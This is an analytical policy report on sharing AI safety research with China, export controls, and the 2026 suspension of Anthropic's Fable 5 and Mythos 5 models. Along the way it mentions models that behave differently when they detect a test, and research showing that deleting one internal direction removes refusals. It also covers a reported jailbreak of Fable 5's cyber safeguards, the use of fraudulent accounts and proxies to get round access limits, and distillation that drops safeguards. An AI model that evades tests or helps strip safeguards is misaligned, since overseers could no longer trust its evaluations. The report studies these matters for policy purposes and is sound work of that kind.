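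Sharing a test can also make it less useful, because a good score shows little about a model whose training data include the questions. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, also notes that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently. Sharing is less of a concern for tests of how often a model gives in to harmful requests, because these tests are partly meant to help developers train models to do better on them.

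### Interpretability, safeguards and verification

Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model, hoping to find out whether it is safe. RAND warns that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired new model designs that were more efficient but no safer. In 2022, for example, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that recognise an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. The designers of H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the usual architecture that need less computation, soon used tasks based on this behaviour to identify what their own designs lacked.

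Efficiency is especially valuable to developers who are short of chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that was still working around limits on computing power that summer. But it is hard to predict which interpretability discovery will lead to a more efficient design, and researchers publish much of this work anyway. A ban on sharing interpretability research would probably block many harmless exchanges for each useful design idea it kept from China.

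The same research can help people remove safeguards. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in each of 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that deleting it made the models answer harmful requests. This gives users access to abilities the developer had tried to block, though it doesn't teach the model anything new.

A filter does not make a model more capable, and an army that has the weights can run the model without it. But a good filter can benefit the recipient indirectly, by letting a company sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies released new models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a Chinese company did the same with an American filter,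 the sales might help pay for its next model. The company could also adapt the filter to block criticism of the government.

Even so, filters against serious misuse are among the better tools to share, and many developers seem to need them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

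Verification tools usually add even less to a model's capabilities. A meter that records how much computing power a training run used does not make the model more capable, and neither do watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, says that such tools can help trace a model's outputs but that developers apply them inconsistently.

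Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, could leak more information. Bucknall and colleagues note that it might reveal properties of a model that its developer did not know about, although current methods are inadequate for language models.

Hardware is the more immediate worry, because engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to build a reliable meter into it, and American export controls exist partly to keep such knowledge from China. A meter that works with any chip would avoid much of this problem. The two sides could also develop the meter as open-source software and pay outsiders to find backdoors.

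### RAND's caution and Carnegie's trade

In January 2025, RAND advised limiting exchanges to management practices, such as how to run a government safety institute, rather than technical work. China had no official equivalent of such an institute at the time, but the next month it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the Western institutes.

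Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, is more willing to share technical work. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons while exchanging some warnings and methods. He thinks tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, could be among the most valuable things to discuss. If a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would probably want even America's adversaries to adopt it.

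Sheehan's and RAND's positions partly overlap. Sheehan would fall back on broader discussions of testing if technical ones proved too risky, and RAND admits that even non-technical advice could help China to use AI more boldly. But RAND's advice is easier to follow because an official only has to decide whether a subject is technical. Sheehan's approach could permit much more useful sharing, but someone has to estimate both of his percentages before the transfer.

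An American developer could start by applying the method to a Chinese open-weight model and measuring how its safety and general abilities change. This would not show how the method affects a more advanced model that the Chinese company keeps private. "25 percent safer" also needs a definition, because a model that refuses 25 percent more harmful requests might cause anywhere from far fewer accidents to just as many.

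Sheehan also values what the two sides learn about each other. If American leaders know nothing about Chinese testing, they may assume that China does none and use that as a reason to hurry. Sheehan does not expect trust, but he thinks specialists can quickly tell from a conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. They can learn this without sharing the best methods, so it is a reason to discuss RAND's safer subjects as well as Sheehan's technical ones.

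### When safer models cause more accidents

Sheehan's example leaves out how people respond to a safer model. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, and says they could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously".

Suppose a country's AI systems cause 100 accidents a year in a million uses, and a shared method cuts accidents per use by 25 per cent. If use stays the same, accidents fall to 75 a year. If people trust the systems more and use them 1.2 million times, there are 90 accidents, and at 1.5 million uses there are about 113. Total accidents rise above the original 100 if use grows by more than a third.

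In general, if a method cuts accidents per use by a fraction *s*, growth of *s*/(1 − *s*) cancels the benefit:

| Cut in accidents per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

This calculation counts only the growth in AI use that the method causes. If use were going to double anyway, accidents would have doubled without the method too. A filter against requests for poison recipes would hardly change how much an army uses AI, but a method that stops reward hacking might change it a lot. Extra use also brings benefits, which the calculation leaves out.

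The kind of use also matters. If the extra uses are military and each military accident does ten times as much damage, growth in use of just over 3 per cent cancels the whole safety gain. This supports RAND's worry about military use. A government could therefore reasonably share a method that makes customer-service software safer but refuse to share one that would mainly persuade generals to rely on AI.

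The capability gain also counts against sharing. Suppose the method makes the rival's models 2 per cent more capable, and the government that shares it considers each percentage point as bad as five ordinary accidents. The gain is then as bad as 10 accidents. Use can grow by only 20 per cent before sharing does more harm than good, because 90 accidents plus the equivalent of 10 more equals the original 100. If each point is as bad as 12.5 accidents, sharing has no net benefit even if use does not grow.

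People will disagree strongly about how harmful it is to make these states' models more capable. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, treats China's advanced AI as a threat to American national security, and anyone who shares that view will consider the harm large.

A selfish government would also ignore accidents that stay inside the rival's borders. If only a fifth of the damage reaches other countries and use does not grow, the method spares outsiders the equivalent of 5 accidents a year, half the harm from the added capability, which is equivalent to 10. Such a government therefore has a much stronger reason to help an adversary prevent an engineered virus or an escaped agent than to help it fix a faulty medical chatbot. Someone who cares equally about Chinese patients would see a stronger case for fixing the chatbot than this government does.

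These calculations work better for frequent accidents than for a single catastrophe. Even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that would kill people everywhere could outweigh a fairly large capability gain. But a method that encourages a state to build much more dangerous systems could raise that chance overall, and accident counts from today's models would not show the increase.

### How far ahead American safety research is

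RAND wrote that the United States "quite clearly leads" China in technical AI safety. If so, Americans have more to give away than to learn by sharing research. Sheehan replied in July 2026 that the lead is "far from guaranteed" and that future breakthroughs might come from China, whose researchers have been very inventive with less computing power.

Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports Concordia's more recent counts of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, a rise of nearly 60 per cent in ten months. If Concordia counted in the same way throughout, monthly output has almost quadrupled in two years.

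These figures show that China has many more people who could understand and improve a shared method than it did in 2024. They count papers without measuring their quality and include no American total, so they do not show that China has caught up with the United States.

The evidence on companies fits RAND's view better. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to the Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for 31, and only nine had results by launch.

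The two findings are compatible because a developer can publish results for one model and release dozens of others without any. The SemiAnalysis figure also includes models from years when few people anywhere ran such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, and the companies may have tested privately. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

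The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest for safety practices. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts the three Chinese companies fifth, sixth and eighth of nine, with the American company xAI seventh and the French company Mistral last. Even Anthropic received only a C+. The ranking uses public data and information from the companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so their scores may partly reflect secrecy.

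The American lead is therefore clearest in what the top few companies test and publish. It is much less certain in research ideas, which make up most of what technical exchanges would transfer. A smaller lead in ideas weakens RAND's case for withholding them, since China would soon find many of them anyway and might have useful ideas of its own to share.

If Chinese companies are slow to run or publish tests, sending them more tests may not help much unless they have a reason to use them. Concordia AI's 2024 review in *AI Safety in China* describes a registration process that already makes companies test models for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. SemiAnalysis says China's binding rules still do not require risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. American specialists could explain to Chinese regulators which dangers they test for and how a company decides whether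 a result is acceptable. That is close to what RAND recommended, and it might improve Chinese AI safety more than another private test set would.

### What anyone can already download

The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are free tools for testing AI models, and Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of safety institutes used both in a joint pilot exercise. The British institute has also released Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for testing agents' cyber abilities. Such tools give testers a common way to set tasks and record results. A government can publish one without including the most sensitive tasks.

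Many companies' safety policies are public too. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, at least 12 companies had frameworks by late 2025 describing the tests and precautions they planned for more capable models. A Chinese company can copy the parts it finds useful without asking permission.

Useful work comes from China as well. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that after concern grew in China about OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework for it and the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced an audit tool. Other Chinese researchers disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform Concordia AI runs to track cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 Chinese and Western developers.

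An export-control official should compare a proposed transfer with what the recipient can already download. Refusing to send a Chinese laboratory a basic testing program achieves little if a similar one is on a public website. The official's decision matters when the transfer involves private test sets, elicitation techniques, unpublished training methods, or help from engineers who know how to use them. Public tools may even make that help more valuable, because a laboratory that already has the software can apply an expert's advice immediately.

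Developers can't always keep sharing their findings openly. The Chinese developer Z.ai published a ledger of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which it said were already public. Colville reports that the ledger later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. This will give the Chinese government more control over when anyone else learns about them.

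## Claude Mythos: a refused Chinese request and an order against foreign access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access the same month, and the company refused. In June the American government went much further, requiring Anthropic for two and a half weeks to have a licence before letting any foreigner use the next version, including Canadian programmers and its own foreign staff. Both decisions concerned hosted access, so their merits depend heavily on how much a rival can gain from using a model it never possesses.

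### Why a model that finds flaws is also a weapon

To find a flaw, a model searches a program's code for places where it handles input unsafely. It then runs the program with an input that should trigger the fault and checks for a crash or a data leak. It may also write an exploit. A bank's security team and a foreign spy both want all of this work done. They differ only at the end, when the team writes a patch and the spy uses the exploit on someone else's computer. The model usually can't distinguish one's request from the other's.

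Governments could exempt reports of software flaws from export controls because each report covers one flaw and goes to people who can fix it. By contrast, someone with unrestricted access to the model can search for flaws in any program they have a copy of and keep the results to themselves.

Anthropic therefore began with a small group of defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in April that the group consisted of 40 organisations in Britain and the United States that provide technology for critical infrastructure. The programme did not include the many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies that, according to a New York Times report quoted by ASIS, run the same software in which Mythos had found flaws.

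### The request in Singapore

At a meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore in April, a think tank representative asked Anthropic to give China access to Mythos. The New York Times reported the exchange on 12 May 2026. According to the Argentine newspaper Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic*, the request did not come formally from the Chinese government, but it alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council. They thought the representative probably had official backing and expected Beijing to try other routes to the same technology. That is plausible, but the published accounts give no evidence beyond the officials' own judgement.

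Export law probably did not require Anthropic to refuse the request. As of April, the published opinions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still treated remote use of software as outside its rules, and a think tank is not obviously a military-intelligence body. Anthropic's policy already excluded users in China, so it could refuse without asking any government.

### Whether a rival's defenders should have the model

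One argument for access is that China and the United States use much of the same software. A criminal who learns to break into a Chinese bank through a common program can often use the same flaw against an American one. More defenders searching the program would find the flaw sooner. But the Glasswing partners were already searching common software, so Chinese defenders would add the most by searching programs used only in China, where repairs help Americans least.

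Timing is a better argument. American officials used to think their best models were about six months ahead of China's, and Ámbito reports that some in government and industry now put the gap at nine months or more. If that is roughly right, Chinese developers will have comparable models fairly soon, and criminals may get them soon after, especially if someone releases the weights. If Chinese hospitals and power companies could use Mythos now, they would have several months to repair their systems before then.

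Access might also make Beijing less afraid, because a government that can check its own networks has less reason to assume that an enemy is already inside them. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, says that in August Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. It says they were also drawing up possible responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

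Opponents can reply that nobody could check what a Chinese user did with the results. A request to search the code of a common router looks the same whether the user wants to protect Chinese routers or break into American ones. The developer could restrict the user to Chinese software, but China and the United States run much of the same software. Even an honest Chinese company might have to pass on what it found under China's 48-hour reporting rule for software flaws.

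Some American officials may have a less public reason to object. According to Ámbito, Washington sees Mythos as a strategic asset that could give it offensive as well as defensive advantages. Repairing Chinese networks would close gaps that American intelligence agencies might want to use. That matters a lot to a government that expects a conflict with China, but much less to someone whose main concern is keeping hospitals in both countries online.

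Refusing open-ended access to the version with few safeguards seems right, mostly because the supplier could not tell whether it was being used for defence or attack. The refusal is harder to justify if it also means withholding everything Mythos finds.

### Sharing the findings and the patches

Chinese users already benefit from some of what Mythos finds. If a Glasswing partner discovers a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker repairs it, customers in China get the update along with those in the United States, without anyone having to decide to share anything with China. But an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Organisations that update slowly could therefore be worse off for a while, wherever they are.

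Patches to common software don't help with programs that only Chinese organisations use. For those, Anthropic could run the model on its own servers and report each flaw to the company responsible for the program, which the exemption for vulnerability disclosure seems to allow. The company would get a list of flaws and perhaps suggested fixes, but it could not direct the model at a target of its choice. A few hundred reports would also be much less useful for training a copy of the model than unrestricted use of it.

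But the recipient would have to trust Anthropic a good deal. The model works best with the source code, and a Chinese bank may not want to upload that to an American company. Wu Xinbo, who directs a centre for American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the American government or military. A Chinese company would also have to wonder whether American agencies had seen the flaws in its software first and whether the list of flaws it received was complete. Americans have the same worry about China's 48-hour rule.

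It is still better to start by sharing findings. A developer could begin with open-source programs that are popular in China, because it already has the code and needs only an address from the recipient to send the report. A mistake would also do less harm, since a bad decision about one report exposes only one flaw.

### The order of June 2026, day by day

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two new versions of its model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for harmful hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user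 who got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous.

Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got the model to provide information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) uses several news reports to reconstruct what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow gap, but he did not persuade them.

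The Commerce Department's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Americans in the United States could still lawfully use both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding.

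The consequences went well beyond chatbot users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warned that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be sending requests to the models without their users knowing. A company would have had to find every such connection and check whether a foreign employee could access it. Foreign politicians took the shutdown as proof that Washington could cut off their access to AI.

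Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington over the weekend, and talks went on for two weeks. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified. The government thus accepted much the same arrangement as Glasswing, which selected users by employer rather than nationality. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline because the exemption did not mention it.

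Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic published a fuller list of its commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them;
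- to tell officials quickly about serious misuse and ways round the safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99 per cent of cases. It admits that the classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. This makes the model somewhat less useful to the defenders who were relying on it.

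### What the government feared

White House adviser David Sacks gave the official explanation on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government then acted reluctantly. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of requests. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then.

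Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these tests are right, a Chinese attacker could already get the same help from a Chinese model.

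Anthropic had an interest in that result, though. Its tests compared models on the flaws in Amazon's report, so they do not show what the same technique might have produced against a harder target, where Fable 5 is supposed to be better than the others. But Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

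The claim that China had already used the jailbreak is unconfirmed. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group with Chinese links, but it could not learn what the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. After the controls ended, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* still described the role of the alleged China link as unclear.

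Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but the dispute made the order look like punishment to some critics. The security rationale would have been easier to believe if Commerce had put its evidence in writing.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how to measure a jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale. It would score how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily someone could discover the technique. Because a scale like this contains no attack instructions, the companies could share it with Chinese developers at very little risk. Both sides could then describe an incident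 without revealing how to repeat it.

### Whether remote access is an export

In its letter, Commerce relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. It also cited an EAR rule under which BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But it is odd to use a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for a programmer in Toronto.

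The category of "technology" caused more trouble because the EAR defines it as information needed for some item, and Commerce did not name one. Model weights probably count as technology, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with them may receive a deemed export. A customer, however, never receives the weights.

The main dispute is over whether a customer who only uses the model receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer sends a prompt, gets an answer, and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that being able to see a technology is not enough for a release, because a release has to reveal something about it. In the three older opinions that Mayer Brown cites, BIS took the same view of software that people use over a network. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access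 Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. A court might take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now, although courts are usually careful about reading much into a bill that hasn't passed.

Commerce's best reply would probably be that if a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of a model's ability from its answers, a method called distillation, then access does eventually reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the running version is not a deemed export. The comparison is useful but doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't cover users abroad, because sending them a controlled program in any form is an export. Distillation may also be a more practical way to copy an AI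 model than reconstruction is for most software.

Another route, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is to treat an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains what someone needs to make a controlled item. The same reasoning can make a model's instructions for producing ricin subject to a licence. It could justify a rule against certain answers, but Commerce restricted the models themselves, even for ordinary uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

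According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also plausibly have argued that Fable 5 was exempt, as published software is, because so many people could already use it. This argument fits poorly with the other defence. The public could use the model as a service, but its weights stayed secret, so Anthropic would have to claim both that it had published the model and that its users never received it.

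No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion faced a difficult case anyway, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

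Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The arguments against the order look stronger than the arguments for it, particularly as it applies to ordinary users in allied countries. But Commerce has never had to defend its interpretation in court and can use it again.

### The control on model weights, and what BIS can still do

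Commerce might have had a firmer legal basis if the government had kept its only export control written for AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and exempted open-weight models. Exporters would have needed a licence for nearly every country, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

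In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. The control on model weights was not formally removed until November 2026, in a rule that also deals with advanced chips. Even while it was in force, the control would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because it covered possession of the weights, not use of the model.

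The current controls are rather backwards. No list entry specifically restricts sending weights to a rival, yet in June Commerce restricted hosted access, which gives away much less. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR's general limits, so a developer needs a licence to send them to a weapons programme or an embargoed state. Another list entry, such as the one for intrusion tools, might also cover some models.

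BIS also has several ways to act quickly:

- It can send another is-informed letter, to Anthropic or to any other developer.
- It can place a type of model in a temporary category of the control list, ECCN 0Y521, which it uses for sensitive items that have no entry yet. Mayer Brown suggests that this would at least tell all developers which abilities concern the government.
- It can write a new permanent entry for weights.
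- It can use its rules on "support" for military intelligence. These restrict services by American companies, so BIS would not have to show that access to a model is an export.

For China, the rules on support are probably the best fit, since they target the users Commerce said it was worried about without restricting Canadian programmers. Their weakness is that military-intelligence officers are unlikely to identify themselves as such when they open accounts.

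The administration also seems to want an informal system. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. A developer that can't predict what will trigger an order may tell officials less about its models' faults, which would be bad for safety.

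### How hosted access leaks

A laboratory that distils a rival's model first writes many questions, often about tasks its own model does badly. It sends them to the rival's model and saves the answers, including any intermediate steps it can see. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The laboratory doesn't need to break into anything. Developers routinely use the same method on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

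In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting requests would not have been enough to catch them. The campaigns concentrated on coding, multi-step reasoning and the use of software tools, which are also much of what a model needs to find flaws in programs.

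Anthropic and the American government both argue that distilled copies of a model can lose the original's safeguards. That makes sense, because a laboratory that wants the model's coding ability has no particular reason to copy its refusals. If they are right, distillation gives a rival the more dangerous part of the model without the safety work.

In April, the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, the government accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's model to build its Kimi K3. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that by September the accused companies also included Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun, and that Moonshot was alleged to have trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

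These claims come mostly from companies that compete with the accused and from a government in a trade dispute with China. The allegation about Fable 5 also implies that Moonshot worked very fast. The public could use the model for three days in June and then from 1 July. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, already describes the accusation on 22 July. Moonshot could have added data from Fable 5 late in training, but that data can hardly explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

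Resellers make this easier because the developer sees a customer in a permitted country and not the laboratory behind it. The Express Tribune reports that the laboratories allegedly reached Claude through proxy services, which ran the networks of false accounts and passed the traffic along. Just Security also reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had developed their own ways around OpenAI's access limits.

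Many hidden users are ordinary businesses with no plan to copy anything. Osawa writes in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because companies there, including large technology firms, were getting round its restrictions. These users might include a Chinese hospital's software supplier that checks its code with Claude.

This evidence does not prove that supervised access for a few Chinese defenders would leak as badly. The February campaigns used thousands of accounts whose owners lied about who they were. A developer that knew its ten users by name could cap their requests, read the logs and hide the model's intermediate steps. One user might still save answers for a laboratory at home, but the laboratory would get far fewer than the February campaigns collected.

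### Developers' own bans on users in China

American developers shut out Chinese users before any law required it. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere, citing national security. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI in China, told AFP that this was the first formal public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. An Anthropic executive expected the ban to reduce the company's revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

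Anthropic's ban depends on where a customer is and who controls the company, while the June order covered foreign nationals and companies incorporated abroad, whoever controlled them. A Chinese citizen working for a French bank in Paris could use Fable 5 under Anthropic's rules but not under the order. Anthropic's rules would bar a Chinese-owned company incorporated in California and staffed there entirely by American citizens, which the order would not have stopped.

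Anthropic explained its reasons more fully in a May 2026 paper. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* summarises the company's fears that China could use advanced models for cyberattacks, speed up its research in every field, and gain an advantage over democracies by adopting AI faster. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers, so the policy protects its business as well as the country. The lost revenue suggests that commercial advantage was not its only motive, at least in the short term.

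A company can make exceptions to its own ban without applying for a licence, as it would have to under a government order. Anthropic could have offered the Chinese side in Singapore a trial on open-source software, or promised to report flaws to Chinese companies. The published accounts contain no such offer, only a refusal. Few companies would make such an exception voluntarily, because they would bear the political risk while most of the benefit went to others.

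Anthropic has tightened enforcement by requiring some customers to submit a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. The co-founder of a start-up in Beijing told Osawa that he lost access to Anthropic's coding tool in the week after the announcement, though he did not know whether the new policy was the reason. Checks like these will probably remove honest users first, because a laboratory that can pay for thousands of false accounts can also pay people in permitted countries to complete the checks.

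## Countries that depend on American or Chinese AI

Anthropic's own bans target one rival of the United States, but the June 2026 order also cut off users in friendly countries. These countries can usually get AI safety tools fairly easily, so they have more reason to worry about losing access later.

A country depends on a foreign AI tool if someone abroad can withdraw it faster than the country can replace it. The degree of dependence varies with who can withdraw the tool, how much warning they give, and what can replace it. If a national agency needs six weeks to choose, test and install a substitute, and the supplier switches the tool off without notice, the agency has no tool for six weeks. With 30 days' notice, it has none for 12 days, and with a tested substitute already running, it has almost no interruption. An agency can therefore use a foreign model heavily without depending on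 it, while one that uses a model only twice a year, for something no other model can do, may depend on it a great deal.

In June the Commerce Department was able to withdraw the two models through Anthropic in one evening. Most people could fall back on Anthropic's older models, but organisations that used Mythos to find software flaws, some of them foreign, had no equal substitute. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access through Project Glasswing.

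### How other countries reacted to the June shutdown

Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. That would help if Anthropic went bankrupt or had another dispute with Washington, but not if the Commerce Department sent OpenAI the same letter. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. Sung Kim, who founded the Korean AI company Upstage and would benefit from less reliance on foreign AI, said the country should "become as self-reliant as we can".

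Chinese companies saw an opportunity. Z.ai posted that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order. It also released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the order.

There is only weak evidence that the shutdown drove foreign users to Chinese models. The most cited figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many different models. Its four most-used models in the week of the order all came from Chinese companies, but the order arrived on the Friday evening, so they must have been popular already. Price is a more likely explanation. According to Gordon, a million tokens (small pieces of text) of output costs $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

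A month later, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cited an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models had more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, but it gave no figure from before June for comparison. OpenRouter's customers are also a poor guide to what a ministry of defence would do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected governments to consider models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada as well as Chinese ones, but he said so within days of the order, and two weeks later the affected models were available again.

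Washington has been warning other countries about the dangers of Chinese models, and the shutdown weakened its argument. MacCarthy points out that these countries will be reluctant to give up Chinese models when American ones might suddenly become unavailable. A government that distrusts both suppliers may reasonably prefer to use models from each.

### The American rule on renting advanced chips

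A model also needs chips to run on, and American companies design most of the best ones. Since 2022 the United States has stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of these chips.

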